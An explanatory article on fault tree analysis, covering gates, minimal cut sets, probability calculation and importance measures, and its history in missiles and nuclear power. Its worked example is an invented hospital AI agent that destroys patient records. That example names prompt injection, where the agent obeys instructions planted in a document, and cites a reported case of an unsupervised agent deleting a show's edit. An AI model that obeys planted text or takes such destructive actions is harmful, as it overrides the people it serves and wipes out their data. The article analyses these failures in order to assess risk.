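# Fault Tree Analysis of AI Catastrophes

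## What is fault tree analysis?

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a particular disaster could happen. The analyst starts with the disaster and asks what must have happened just before it, then repeats the question for each answer until reaching failures simple enough to check or assign a probability. Engineers devised the method in the early 1960s to find out how a nuclear missile might launch by accident, and it later became a standard tool in nuclear power and aerospace. Since 2016 researchers have proposed or drawn fault trees for catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI).

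### The parts of a tree

Take a house fire that spreads while everyone is asleep. It needs a fire, and it needs a smoke alarm that stays silent. The alarm may stay silent because its battery is flat or because its sensor is defective. Drawn as a tree, the reasoning looks like this:

```
Fire spreads undetected                 (top event)
└─ AND
   ├─ A fire starts in the kitchen      (basic event)
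   └─ The smoke alarm stays silent      (intermediate event)
      └─ OR
         ├─ The battery is flat         (basic event)
         └─ The sensor is defective     (basic event)
```

A fault tree traces the causes of a single undesired outcome, defined in advance, called the top event. At the bottom are basic events, which are failures or conditions that the analyst does not break down further. Calculating the probability of the top event requires a probability for each basic event. Events in between are called intermediate events. Gates connect the events. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the gate's inputs occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one does.

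Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for the company's aircraft engineers, gives a simple test for choosing between OR and AND gates. If an event would cause the one above it by itself, the analyst uses an OR gate. Otherwise, the analyst works out what else is necessary and uses an AND gate. A flat battery silences the alarm by itself, so it goes under an OR gate. A fire spreads undetected only if the alarm is also silent, so those two events go under an AND gate. The fire and the flat battery together form a minimal cut set, a combination of events that causes the top event but would not if any one of them were removed.

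Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) insist in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, that each input to an OR gate is a more specific description of the output, not a cause of it. For example, "alarm silent because of a flat battery" is one version of "alarm silent". Only the inputs to an AND gate cause its output, and they do so jointly. If an input to an OR gate seems to cause the output, the analyst has probably forgotten a second condition. Someone who put "a fire starts" under an OR gate directly below "fire spreads undetected" would have forgotten that the alarm must also fail.

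Most trees need little more than these two gates, but a couple of other symbols are common. An INHIBIT gate is an AND gate with one input and one enabling condition. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's update of the 1981 manual, gives the example of a rubber O-ring seal that fails in the cold if the temperature drops below the point at which the rubber stops being pliable. A diamond marks an undeveloped event, which the analyst has not broken down into causes, either because it matters too little or because the information is missing. The symbol does not show which of these reasons applies.

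Every event in a fault tree either occurs or does not, which suits a fire or a crash better than a valve that opens halfway. Vesely and colleagues stress that the tree is a qualitative model, which analysts can, and often do, quantify. The household tree is of some use even without numbers, because it shows that only one alarm stands between a kitchen fire and the top event, and that either of two faults will disable that alarm.

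### Rules for building one

People at first regarded drawing fault trees as an art. Vesely and colleagues report that successful trees turned out to follow common rules, and they wrote the rules down. The first rule is to state precisely in every box what the fault is and when it occurs, for example "motor fails to start when power is applied" rather than "motor problem". They advise enlarging the box if the statement does not fit.

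The "when" is there because a component can do what its designers intended and still cause trouble. If a drawbridge opens on the operator's command but at the wrong moment, the bridge has not failed, but the handbook calls the event a fault, a wider category that includes failures. The same chapter includes a story from the American Civil War, in which General Beauregard sent an officer three successive messages by three riders. All three riders arrived, so an analyst looking only for failures would have found none, but they arrived in the wrong order and the battle went worse as a result.

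The next rule is to look for the immediate cause, also known as "think small". Stamatelatos and colleagues explain it with a faucet that gives no water. The immediate causes are that the faucet is blocked or that no water is reaching it. Only after writing down both does the analyst move one step upstream, to the next valve, and look for the immediate causes there. This keeps the analyst from jumping straight to the water company or a burst main in the street.

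Analysts build the tree in small steps to avoid missing causes. Suppose a signal has to pass through device D to reach device E, and the top event is "no signal to E". An analyst who jumps straight to "no input to D" leaves out the case in which D received its input but was broken, and nothing in the finished tree shows that this branch is missing.

A third rule is called "No Miracles". If a component's normal working would pass a fault along, the analyst assumes that it works normally and does not count on a lucky breakdown to stop the accident. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written for the Minuteman missile in the 1960s, already contained this assumption. If normal working would block the fault, as a working smoke alarm does, another fault must defeat it before the accident can continue, so the analyst joins the two faults with an AND gate. To prevent haste, two smaller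 rules require the analyst to finish all the inputs to one gate before developing any of them, and to write down the event between any two connected gates.

The analyst also has to decide where to stop extending the tree. Vesely and colleagues say this depends on the tree's purpose, and that a tree meant to produce a probability should end at component failures for which data are obtainable. Boeing had similarly asked its fellow contractors to pursue each branch to the level at which they could readily substantiate the probability of failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues allow going further down if someone has to make a decision about a subcomponent, or if two branches may share a dependency, such as a power supply, that becomes visible only at a lower level.

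Otherwise they regard extra depth as harmful. A valve has over a hundred parts, most of which have no failure records, so a tree that goes down to the parts replaces one decent estimate with a hundred poor ones. Their maxim is "too much detail, too much uncertainty", and in their experience analysts go too deep more often than they stop too soon. All this advice assumes that some level of the tree has data, as it does for valves.

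### What a tree covers

A fault tree contains only the causes of its top event, not everything that can go wrong with a system. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate this with a pipe that runs from a source through two valves to a receiver. If the top event is "no flow to the receiver", it occurs if the source is dry or either valve blocks the flow, so every gate is an OR gate. If the top event is "inadvertent flow to the receiver", the source must release water when it should not and both valves must let it through, so every gate is an AND gate. The same pipe therefore has two trees with opposite logic. The trees also need different failure data, since a valve that sticks shut and a valve that sticks open are different problems.

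The analysis therefore depends heavily on the choice of top event. Vesely and colleagues warn that a very general top event makes the analysis unmanageable and a very specific one gives too narrow a view. Their suggestions include the loss of a submerged submarine, the premature full-scale yield of a nuclear warhead, and a car that does not start. They prefer to analyse failures rather than successes because people agree on failures more easily. People can dispute whether a new aircraft is a success, but they agree that a crash is a failure. For the Minuteman missile, analysts covered the whole system with three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor, and a faulty launch. Boeing defined such terms exactly. In its worked example, an inadvertent launch meant at least the removal of the silo cover and the ignition of the first stage.

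The second limit is the analyst's judgement. The 1981 handbook restricts a tree to the "most credible" faults and the 2002 one to "realistic" faults, and both leave the analyst to decide which faults qualify. Stamatelatos and colleagues list ground rules from past analyses that exclude conditions a component wasn't designed for, and most wiring and piping faults, because these are rare. The rules also exclude human "errors of commission", in which a person does something unforeseen, because the range of possible actions is almost unlimited, but they keep errors of omission, such as not switching on a pump. These rules are sensible for an engineer with a deadline, but they exclude the kind of event that many people fear most from an AI system acting on its own.

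Omissions of this sort can ruin a calculation. Vesely and colleagues imagine an analyst who studies events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and ignores others, outside the chosen boundary, at about 1 in 10,000. The designers then add a backup, so that two independent failures must coincide:

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

The tree now gives a failure probability of one in a million, but the ignored events still have a probability of one in 10,000, so the system is a hundred times less safe than its owners believe. One interpretation of a result like 10⁻¹⁶ is that the system will fail in some way that nobody considered.

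### Methods that run forward

Fault tree analysis is a deductive method, in which the analyst starts with an outcome and reasons back to its causes. Vesely and colleagues compare this to Sherlock Holmes reconstructing a crime, or to investigators asking why the *Titanic* sank. In an inductive method, the analyst instead supposes that some part has failed and asks what happens next.

Failure mode and effects analysis is the simplest of these. The analyst lists each component, the ways it can fail, and how each failure would affect the system. The handbook's example has two amplifiers working in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. In 90 per cent of failures the amplifier goes "open", which does no harm because the other keeps working. A short circuit, which accounts for 5 per cent, disables the whole system, and the handbook conservatively treats the remaining 5 per cent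 as equally serious. Each amplifier therefore has two critical failure modes, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁴ across both amplifiers. The method examines failures one at a time, so it misses accidents that require two or three together. Stamatelatos and colleagues also reject combining such tables into a fault tree, because the listed causes may be incomplete and the tables don't show how they relate.

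An event tree starts from a single initiating event and runs forward through the success or failure of each safeguard, meaning any measure meant to stop a failure from reaching the top event. In the house example, the tree would start with the kitchen fire and branch on whether the alarm sounds, then on whether the occupants put the fire out. Each path would have a different ending. A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at one central event. If that event were the kitchen fire, the fault tree of its causes would be on the left and the event tree of its consequences on the right.

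Large safety studies work both backward and forward. Probabilistic risk assessment is the wider practice of listing accident scenarios and estimating their likelihood and consequences, usually with fault trees and event trees. Event trees set out the sequence of events in each scenario. Where no data exist for the failure of a whole safeguard, a fault tree is used to estimate its likelihood from the failures of its parts. Stamatelatos and colleagues want both methods because working backward keeps attention on the event that matters, while working forward helps catch scenarios that nobody had thought to start from.

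### From missiles to reactors

According to Ericson (1999), a set of slides on the method's history, H. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis with A. Mearns around 1961. The US Air Force wanted to evaluate the launch control system of Minuteman, its nuclear-armed intercontinental missile. Other accounts give 1962, probably because Bell's written study, which Boeing cites as the source of the idea, is dated 15 September 1962. Dave Haasl, a Boeing engineer, recognised the technique's value in 1963, and according to Ericson, the company began applying it to the entire missile in 1964.

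The aims of Boeing's plan were to determine the probabilities of inadvertent and faulty launches, identify the failures that contributed too much to them, and recommend corrections. Seven contractors, each responsible for its own equipment, were to draw detailed trees, and an integrating contractor was to combine them. Boeing then adapted the method to aircraft, including its planned supersonic transport.

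Haasl also links the missile work to nuclear power, because from 1975 he helped teach a system safety course to more than 200 staff and contractors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The 1981 handbook, which he co-wrote, grew out of that course. The Reactor Safety Study had applied fault trees and event trees to American power plants a few years earlier, and a review group wanted the regulator to use both more widely. Vesely and colleagues published the handbook on the group's advice. NASA began to use the method seriously only after it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. According to *Fault Tree Analysis*, an overview by the engineering association IEEE, the technique also spread to chemical and pharmaceutical engineering and now has an international standard, IEC 61025.

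Fault trees for AI catastrophes use these terms and some specific to AI. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, so it can carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do under set conditions. It is the closest counterpart in AI to the laboratory tests Boeing used to get failure rates for aircraft parts.

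## How does a fault tree yield minimal cut sets and a probability?

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to tidy its databases. The agent can read documents, run commands and delete files. The top event is that the agent permanently destroys the group's patient records within a year. This example is invented but plausible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped the finished season of a television show.

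Three things must go wrong together before the hospital group loses its records. The agent has to issue a destructive command, the permission check that should block the command has to let it through, and the backups have to fail. Each of these can happen in two ways:

```
Agent irrecoverably destroys the records within a year    (top event, T)
└─ AND
   ├─ Agent issues a destructive command                  (E1)
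   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ A: the model errs
   │     └─ B: the model obeys text planted in a document
   ├─ Permission check lets the command through           (E2)
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ C: the agent's credentials are over-broad
   │     └─ X: a rule in the check is faulty
   └─ Backups cannot restore the records                  (E3)
      └─ OR
         ├─ C: the agent's credentials are over-broad
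         └─ Y: the backup, which nobody has tested, does not work
```

Security researchers call event B prompt injection. Someone hides an instruction in a document, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. The credentials in event C are the passwords and keys that determine what the agent may do. If an administrator has given them too much access, the permission check accepts the destructive command, and the same credentials let it reach the backups.

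C therefore appears under two gates. Repeated basic events are common in real trees. For example, *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) analyses a tree for a worker with COVID-19 being present on a work site, and four of its basic events recur. Repeated events are the main reason why calculating with a fault tree takes more than multiplying and adding from the bottom up.

### Expanding the tree

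Analysts first translate the tree into Boolean algebra, the algebra of statements that are either true or false. A plus sign stands for OR and a dot for AND, and each gate gets one equation:

T = E1 · E2 · E3
E1 = A + B
E2 = C + X
E3 = C + Y

In the top-down method, the analyst starts with the equation for the top event and replaces each intermediate event with its causes until only basic events remain:

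T = (A + B) · (C + X) · (C + Y)

The brackets multiply out as they do in school algebra. Taking one event from each bracket in every possible way gives eight products:

T = A·C·C + A·C·Y + A·X·C + A·X·Y + B·C·C + B·C·Y + B·X·C + B·X·Y

Two rules that ordinary algebra lacks now shorten the list. The idempotent law says that C·C = C, because requiring the same event twice is no different from requiring it once. A·C·C becomes A·C, and B·C·C becomes B·C. The absorption law says that C + C·Y = C. Every case in which C and Y both occur is already a case in which C occurs, so the longer product adds nothing. By the same reasoning A·C makes A·C·Y and A·X·C redundant, and B·C makes B·C·Y and B·X·C redundant. Four products remain:

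T = A·C + B·C + A·X·Y + B·X·Y

These are the minimal cut sets: {A,C}, {B,C}, {A,X,Y} and {B,X,Y}.

The top gate has three inputs, but two of the cut sets contain only two events. Over-broad credentials defeat both the permission check and the backups, so one mistake by the model or one planted instruction is then enough to destroy the records. Counting the branches under the top gate would wrongly suggest that the hospital group could lose its records only after three failures.

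Nicoletti and colleagues define cut sets through the structure function, which takes the state of each basic event (1 if it has occurred, 0 if it has not) and returns the state of the top event. A cut set is any set of basic events, minimal or not, for which the function returns 1. The hospital tree has five basic events and so 2⁵ = 32 possible states. The records are gone in 15 of them, and each of those 15 contains at least one of the four minimal cut sets.

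Analysts can also work from the bottom up, starting with the gates that have only basic events below them. Vesely and colleagues find this more laborious, but it also yields the minimal cut sets of every intermediate event. Both methods give the same answer. Two analysts may draw different-looking but equivalent trees, but the minimal cut sets for a given top event are unique. In the handbook's practice example, a tree with five gates and three basic events that each appear twice reduces to C + A·B. The same expression describes a water supply with one valve and two pumps, which stops if the valve sticks shut or both pumps fail.

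### What the cut sets show without any probabilities

An analyst first looks for a cut set with only one event, known as a single point of failure. The hospital tree has none. If a regulator required that no single failure could destroy patient records, the analyst could check compliance by confirming that every minimal cut set has at least two events.

The next step is to count the events in each set. Both two-event sets contain C, and every set without C has three events. A hospital manager could therefore identify the credentials as the weak point before anyone estimates a probability. Stamatelatos and colleagues also advise checking the tree by starting with the shortest sets and asking whether each would really cause the top event.

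A fault tree also yields minimal path sets. A minimal path set is a smallest combination of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not occur. To find these sets, the analyst swaps the AND and OR gates, replaces every event with its absence, and expands the new tree as before. The hospital tree has three: {A,B}, {C,X} and {C,Y}. The records survive the year if neither event in any one of these sets occurs. C is in two of the three, so fixing the faulty rule or testing the backup does not guarantee that the records survive while the credentials remain too broad.

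Vesely and colleagues used a pressure tank to teach this kind of reading. A pump fills the tank in 60 seconds, and a pressure switch should then cut the pump's power through a relay. A timer is the backup in case the switch sticks. If the pump keeps running, the tank bursts. The tree has five minimal cut sets. Two are single events, a defect in the tank and a relay that fails to open. The other three each combine a failure of the pressure switch with a failure of one other part.

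The authors picked out the relay before calculating any probabilities, because it is a single point of failure and a moving part is more likely to fail than a tank. The calculation confirmed this, with the relay accounting for about 86 per cent of the total probability and the tank for 14 per cent. The pressure switch is more than three times as likely to fail as the relay, but the sets that contain it contribute less than 0.1 per cent, because the switch does harm only if something else fails too. When the authors set this exercise for students, the most common error was to go directly from the burst tank to the pressure switch, which left the relay out of the tree.

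They also concluded from the exercise that AND gates should be as near the top of the tree as possible, because this removes single-event cut sets. Their counterexample is a family car, which any of several single faults would immobilise. The hospital tree has its AND gate at the top, so it has no single points of failure, but the repeated event still reduces the number of failures needed from three to two.

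### From cut sets to a probability

The basic events in this example have invented probabilities: A = 0.02, B = 0.05, C = 0.01, X = 0.1 and Y = 0.05. How to obtain such figures for a model's behaviour is a separate problem. For A and B, the probability is the chance that the event happens at least once during the year. For C, X and Y, it is the chance that the weakness exists when the destructive command arrives. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each weakness is present either all year or not at all.

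Assume also that the five events are independent, so that learning that one has occurred does not change the probability of the others. The probability of a cut set is then the product of the probabilities of its members:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| {A,C} | 0.02 × 0.01 | 0.00020 |
| {B,C} | 0.05 × 0.01 | 0.00050 |
| {A,X,Y} | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.00010 |
| {B,X,Y} | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.00025 |
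| Sum | | 0.00105 |

The three-event set {B,X,Y} is more probable than the two-event set {A,C}. Engineers often rank cut sets by size because, when component failure probabilities are around 1 in 1,000, each additional event makes a set about a thousand times less likely. Vesely and colleagues warn that ranking by size gives only a general indication. Size is a poor guide in the hospital tree because the individual probabilities range from 1 to 10 per cent.

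The sum of 0.00105 is slightly too high. In a year in which A, B and C all occur, both {A,C} and {B,C} have occurred, and the sum counts that year twice. Inclusion-exclusion is the standard correction. For two cut sets M1 and M2 it reads:

P(M1 or M2) = P(M1) + P(M2) − P(M1 and M2)

With more sets, the analyst adds the individual probabilities, subtracts the probability of every pair occurring together, adds back every group of three, subtracts every group of four, and so on. The hospital tree has six pairs. The largest overlap is between {A,C} and {B,C}, which occur together if A, B and C all do, with a probability of 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00001. All six pairs come to 0.0000186. Any three of the sets together involve all five basic events, which have a joint probability of 0.00000005. There are four such groups of three and one group of four, so the full calculation is:

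0.00105 − 0.0000186 + 0.0000002 − 0.00000005 = 0.00103155

The exact probability is therefore about 0.00103, or roughly 1 in 970.

The exact calculation needs 15 terms for four cut sets and more than a billion for 30, so analysts usually stop after the first sum, which is 0.00105 for the hospital tree. This is called the rare-event approximation because it ignores the chance that two cut sets occur together. Here it is 1.8 per cent too high. According to Vesely and colleagues, the result is generally within 10 per cent of the true value if the total is below 0.1, and any error is on the cautious side. Analysts can check the result by also subtracting the pairs, which gives a figure that is too low. For the hospital tree, this puts the true value between 0.0010314 and 0.00105.

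The approximation is inaccurate when the basic events are likely. Suppose A = 0.5, B = 0.8, C = 0.5, X = 0.6 and Y = 0.7. The cut set probabilities then add up to 1.196, which is impossible for a probability, and the exact answer is 0.639. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell users to switch to a more accurate method if the sum exceeds 0.1, and note that much fault tree software adds up the cut set probabilities by default.

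Adding the cut set probabilities errs on the cautious side, but multiplying the event probabilities within each cut set still assumes that the events are independent. If one careless administrator tends to hand out broad credentials, write faulty rules and skip backup tests, then X and Y occur together more often than 0.1 × 0.05 implies. Vesely and colleagues warn that for trees with no single-event cut sets, such as this one, dependencies missing from the tree may make the true probability far higher than the calculated one. In that case, the result is useful for comparing designs but not as an absolute figure.

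### The cost of a repeated event

There is a more obvious way to calculate the answer, and it is wrong. An analyst could work out each gate in turn, starting with the OR gates:

P(E1) = 0.02 + 0.05 − 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.069
P(E2) = 0.01 + 0.1 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.109
P(E3) = 0.01 + 0.05 − 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0595

Multiplying these at the AND gate gives 0.069 × 0.109 × 0.0595 = 0.00045, less than half the true figure.

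The error lies in multiplying E2 by E3 as though they were independent. The general rule for an AND gate uses a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that the other has occurred:

P(E2 and E3) = P(E2) × P(E3, given E2)

The backups have a 0.0595 chance of failing when nothing is known about the permission check. If the check has failed, that chance rises to 0.137, because the cause may be overly broad credentials (C), which would make the backups fail too. The gate-by-gate method ignores this connection and in effect treats C as two separate faults, each with its own 1 per cent chance.

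As *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) explains, calculating from the bottom up is correct only if the inputs to each gate are independent, which is generally not so if they share events further down. Strictly speaking, a fault tree with a repeated event isn't a tree at all, since two branches lead to the same place. For small cases the analyst can remove the repetition by rearranging the algebra. (C + X) · (C + Y) is equal to C + X·Y, so the top event becomes:

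T = (A + B) · (C + X·Y)

Each basic event now appears only once, so gate-by-gate calculation works. The second bracket has a probability of 0.01 + 0.005 − 0.00005 = 0.01495, and 0.069 × 0.01495 gives the correct probability of 0.00103.

Inconsistent labelling can cause the same mistake. If one analyst writes "over-broad credentials" in the permission branch and another writes "excessive access rights" in the backup branch, the software will treat one fault as two. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that under an AND gate this makes a single failure look like a double one. They recommend agreeing on names before building the tree, because renaming events in a finished tree is difficult and likely to introduce more errors.

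The figure of 0.00045 would be correct for a different hospital group, where the agent needs one set of credentials for the live records and another for the backups, and different people issue them, so that each set has an independent 1 per cent chance of being too broad. There are then eight minimal cut sets, each containing three events. The probability of losing the records falls by 57 per cent, although the model, the permission rules and the people who issue credentials are no more reliable than before.

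### Which failure to fix first

Suppose the hospital group has money for one fix. Importance measures are numbers used to rank the basic events, and two of the most common give B and C different rankings.

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing a given event. The analyst adds up those cut sets and divides by the sum over all of them:

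B: (0.00050 + 0.00025) ÷ 0.00105 = 0.71
C: (0.00020 + 0.00050) ÷ 0.00105 = 0.67

The shares for all five events add up to more than 1, because each cut set counts once for every event in it.

The Birnbaum importance of an event is the probability of the top event if that event is certain, minus the probability of the top event if it is impossible. If C is certain, any destructive command destroys the records, so the probability is 0.069. If C is impossible, the loss also requires X and Y, so the probability is 0.069 × 0.005 = 0.000345. The difference is 0.069 after rounding. For B, the two probabilities are 0.01495 and 0.000299, which differ by about 0.015.

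| Basic event | Probability | Fussell-Vesely | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: model errs | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.014 |
| B: model obeys planted text | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.015 |
| C: over-broad credentials | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.069 |
| X: faulty rule | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.0034 |
| Y: untested backup | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.0068 |

The rankings differ because an event's own probability affects its Fussell-Vesely importance but not its Birnbaum importance. A and B are in the same position in the tree and have almost equal Birnbaum values, but B has the larger Fussell-Vesely value because it is more likely. C is one-fifth as likely as B but raises the risk far more when it occurs, because it removes two safeguards. Multiplying an event's Birnbaum value by its probability gives the amount by which the risk would fall if the event became impossible. This is 0.0147 × 0.05 = 0.00073 for B and 0.0687 × 0.01 = 0.00069 for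 C, so the two reductions are nearly equal.

Whether the hospital group should spend its money on B or C depends on what reduction the money buys. If it can eliminate one event completely, Fussell-Vesely is the better guide, and B is the slightly better choice. Removing B lowers the probability of losing the records to 0.00030, while removing C lowers it to 0.00035. Halving B's probability also reduces the risk slightly more than halving C's. If the money instead buys a reduction of one percentage point, Birnbaum is the better guide, and C is the better choice. Lowering C from 1 per cent to zero reduces the risk by 0.00069, while lowering B from 5 per cent to 4 reduces it by only 0.00015.

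In practice, the case for C looks stronger. An administrator can narrow an agent's credentials and check the result, whereas training a model to ignore every planted instruction is an open-ended task. To match the benefit of removing C entirely, the hospital group would have to cut B from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. B's lead on Fussell-Vesely also depends on the estimate for C. If C's true probability were 1.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent, C would rank first on both measures.

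Stamatelatos and colleagues describe two related measures. Risk reduction worth is the fall in the top event's probability if a given event cannot occur. Risk achievement worth, which they recommend for contingency planning, is the rise if the event is certain to occur. An administrator who discovers that the agent's credentials are too broad faces a 6.9 per cent chance of losing the records that year, 67 times the earlier figure, and has good reason to suspend the agent until someone corrects the credentials. All these measures assume that the tree stays the same, so they do not cover a redesign such as issuing separate credentials for the backups.

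The same source reports that in many past analyses, fewer than 20 per cent of the basic events accounted for more than 90 per cent of the top event's probability. The importances also tended to fall into groups that differed by factors of ten or more, so the ranking held even when the data were rough. Industries have used such rankings to cut spending on activities such as testing and maintenance by as much as 40 per cent without raising the probability of the top event. The hospital tree's Fussell-Vesely values run only from 0.29 to 0.71, so better data could easily reorder them. C's Birnbaum importance is almost five times B's, so that ordering is much less likely to change.

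### Solving large trees

The hospital tree is small enough to expand by hand, but larger trees can have far too many products for that. An AND gate over several OR gates yields one product for each combination of their inputs, so a system with ten safeguards that can each fail in ten ways has ten billion products. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets. Finding the exact probability is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every tree.

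The traditional remedy is to discard cut sets that are too large or too improbable to matter. The Reactor Safety Study kept only the sets with one or two events when it calculated the effect of independent failures. For the hospital tree, that rule would discard {A,X,Y} and {B,X,Y}, which make up a third of the total. Later programs instead drop sets below a cutoff probability, such as 10⁻¹², and estimate how much the discarded sets could add up to.

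A binary decision diagram avoids the cut sets altogether. It is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the basic events, always in the same order. For the hospital tree the program might begin with C. If the credentials are too broad, it goes straight to A, and if the answer there is no, to B. If the credentials are in order, it must first ask about X and then Y, and it reaches A only if both have occurred. Four paths through the chart end with the loss of the records:

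| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C and A | 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.000200 |
| C and B, but not A | 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.05 | 0.000490 |
| X, Y and A, but not C | 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 | 0.000099 |
| X, Y and B, but neither C nor A | 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.05 | 0.000243 |
| Sum | | 0.001032 |

No two of these paths can occur in the same year, because any two differ in the answer to at least one question. The program can therefore add their probabilities without correcting for overlap, and the sum is exact. The repeated event C doesn't distort the result either, since each path includes the question about C only once.

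The order of the questions affects the size of the chart. The order C, X, Y, A, B takes five question boxes, but X, A, Y, B, C takes eight. The difference grows quickly in larger trees, and finding the best order is still a research problem. Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (*BDDs Strike Back*, 2022) tested a program of this kind on 215 fault trees, the largest with 1,567 basic events. It was competitive with existing tools, though they say its choice of order was not yet optimal and sometimes slowed it down.

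Another exact method rescues the bottom-up calculation. In *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023), the algorithm leaves a shared event as a symbol until it has dealt with every place where the event occurs. For the hospital tree, the permission check fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9C and the backups with probability 0.05 + 0.95C. Their product is:

0.005 + 0.14C + 0.855C²

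Since C·C is C, the C² becomes C, and the expression simplifies to 0.005 + 0.995C. Substituting 0.01 for C gives 0.01495, the correct value from before. The wrong answer of 0.00045 came from substituting 0.01 before replacing C² with C, which squared the 0.01.

Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend using decision diagrams and cut sets together. The diagram gives an exact probability, which matters most if many basic events are likely, while the cut sets show which combinations of failures a design change must prevent. They do not consider an exact probability essential for most purposes. A sum over the leading cut sets is generally accurate to at least two significant figures, and the input probabilities are generally less accurate than that.

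## How well did fault tree estimates hold up in nuclear power and spaceflight?

Most fault tree probabilities are hard to check because they concern disasters that have not happened. In nuclear power and spaceflight, however, engineers made estimates before accidents occurred, and analysts later compared the two. Both fields also had records of how often parts such as pumps and valves fail, so their estimates had a better chance of being accurate than those in almost any other field.

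### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts for the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. The experts put it at about one in a million per reactor per year, though the commission admitted that no one would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1972 the commission began a more rigorous study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took three years and 60 people, and cost about $4 million. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400 after its report number. It was the first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants.

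Rasmussen's team could not count meltdowns. American commercial reactors of the type it studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without melting any fuel. The team therefore built its estimate from smaller failures. Event trees set out what could follow an initial failure such as a burst cooling pipe, and fault trees supplied the probability that each safeguard would fail, from records of pumps, pipes and valves and from the likelihood of operator and maintenance errors. Each path through an event tree then had a frequency:

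frequency of path = frequency of initial failure × probability that the safeguards on the path fail

In a made-up example, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, so that path melts a core once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team defined thousands of paths and added up the frequencies of those that ended in a melted core. The total was about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance per year across the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by 1980.

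The team estimated that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of about five in either direction. For a core melt, that would mean a probability between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The team conceded that it could not prove it had considered every accident, but thought it was unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the total. The executive summary also told the public that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was.

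### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

In 1977 the NRC asked seven experts with differing views on nuclear safety, chaired by H. W. Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, but could not say by how much.

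The reviewers found reasons why the estimate could be too high and others why it could be too low. Rasmussen's team had made the risk look higher by often choosing cautious values and by giving no credit for operators who improvise, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. But the team could also have missed some of the risk, because it had treated common-cause failures inadequately and nobody could be sure that its list of accidents was complete. Data were missing for many inputs, and some of the statistical methods were wrong. The reviewers also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the total.

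One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, went further in a footnote, doubting that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. His objection applies to every such study, even one with carefully chosen statistics.

The NRC responded that it did not regard the study's estimates of overall risk as reliable. The reviewers had taken no position on whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but the industry's consultants thought it was too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. The consultants agreed with Lewis that the study understated its uncertainty, and thought its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

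A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, six months after the review. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks and human error among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The NRC's online history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), says the accident rescued the study from irrelevance.

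### Predicted and observed meltdowns

Chernobyl followed in 1986, and in 2011 three reactors melted at Fukushima after a tsunami. Analysts disagree about which accidents to count when comparing this record with the estimate of one in 20,000. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted, which adds two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as does *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), an NRC report, collects several other counts, including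 a broad one by Thomas Cochran that covers early experimental reactors.

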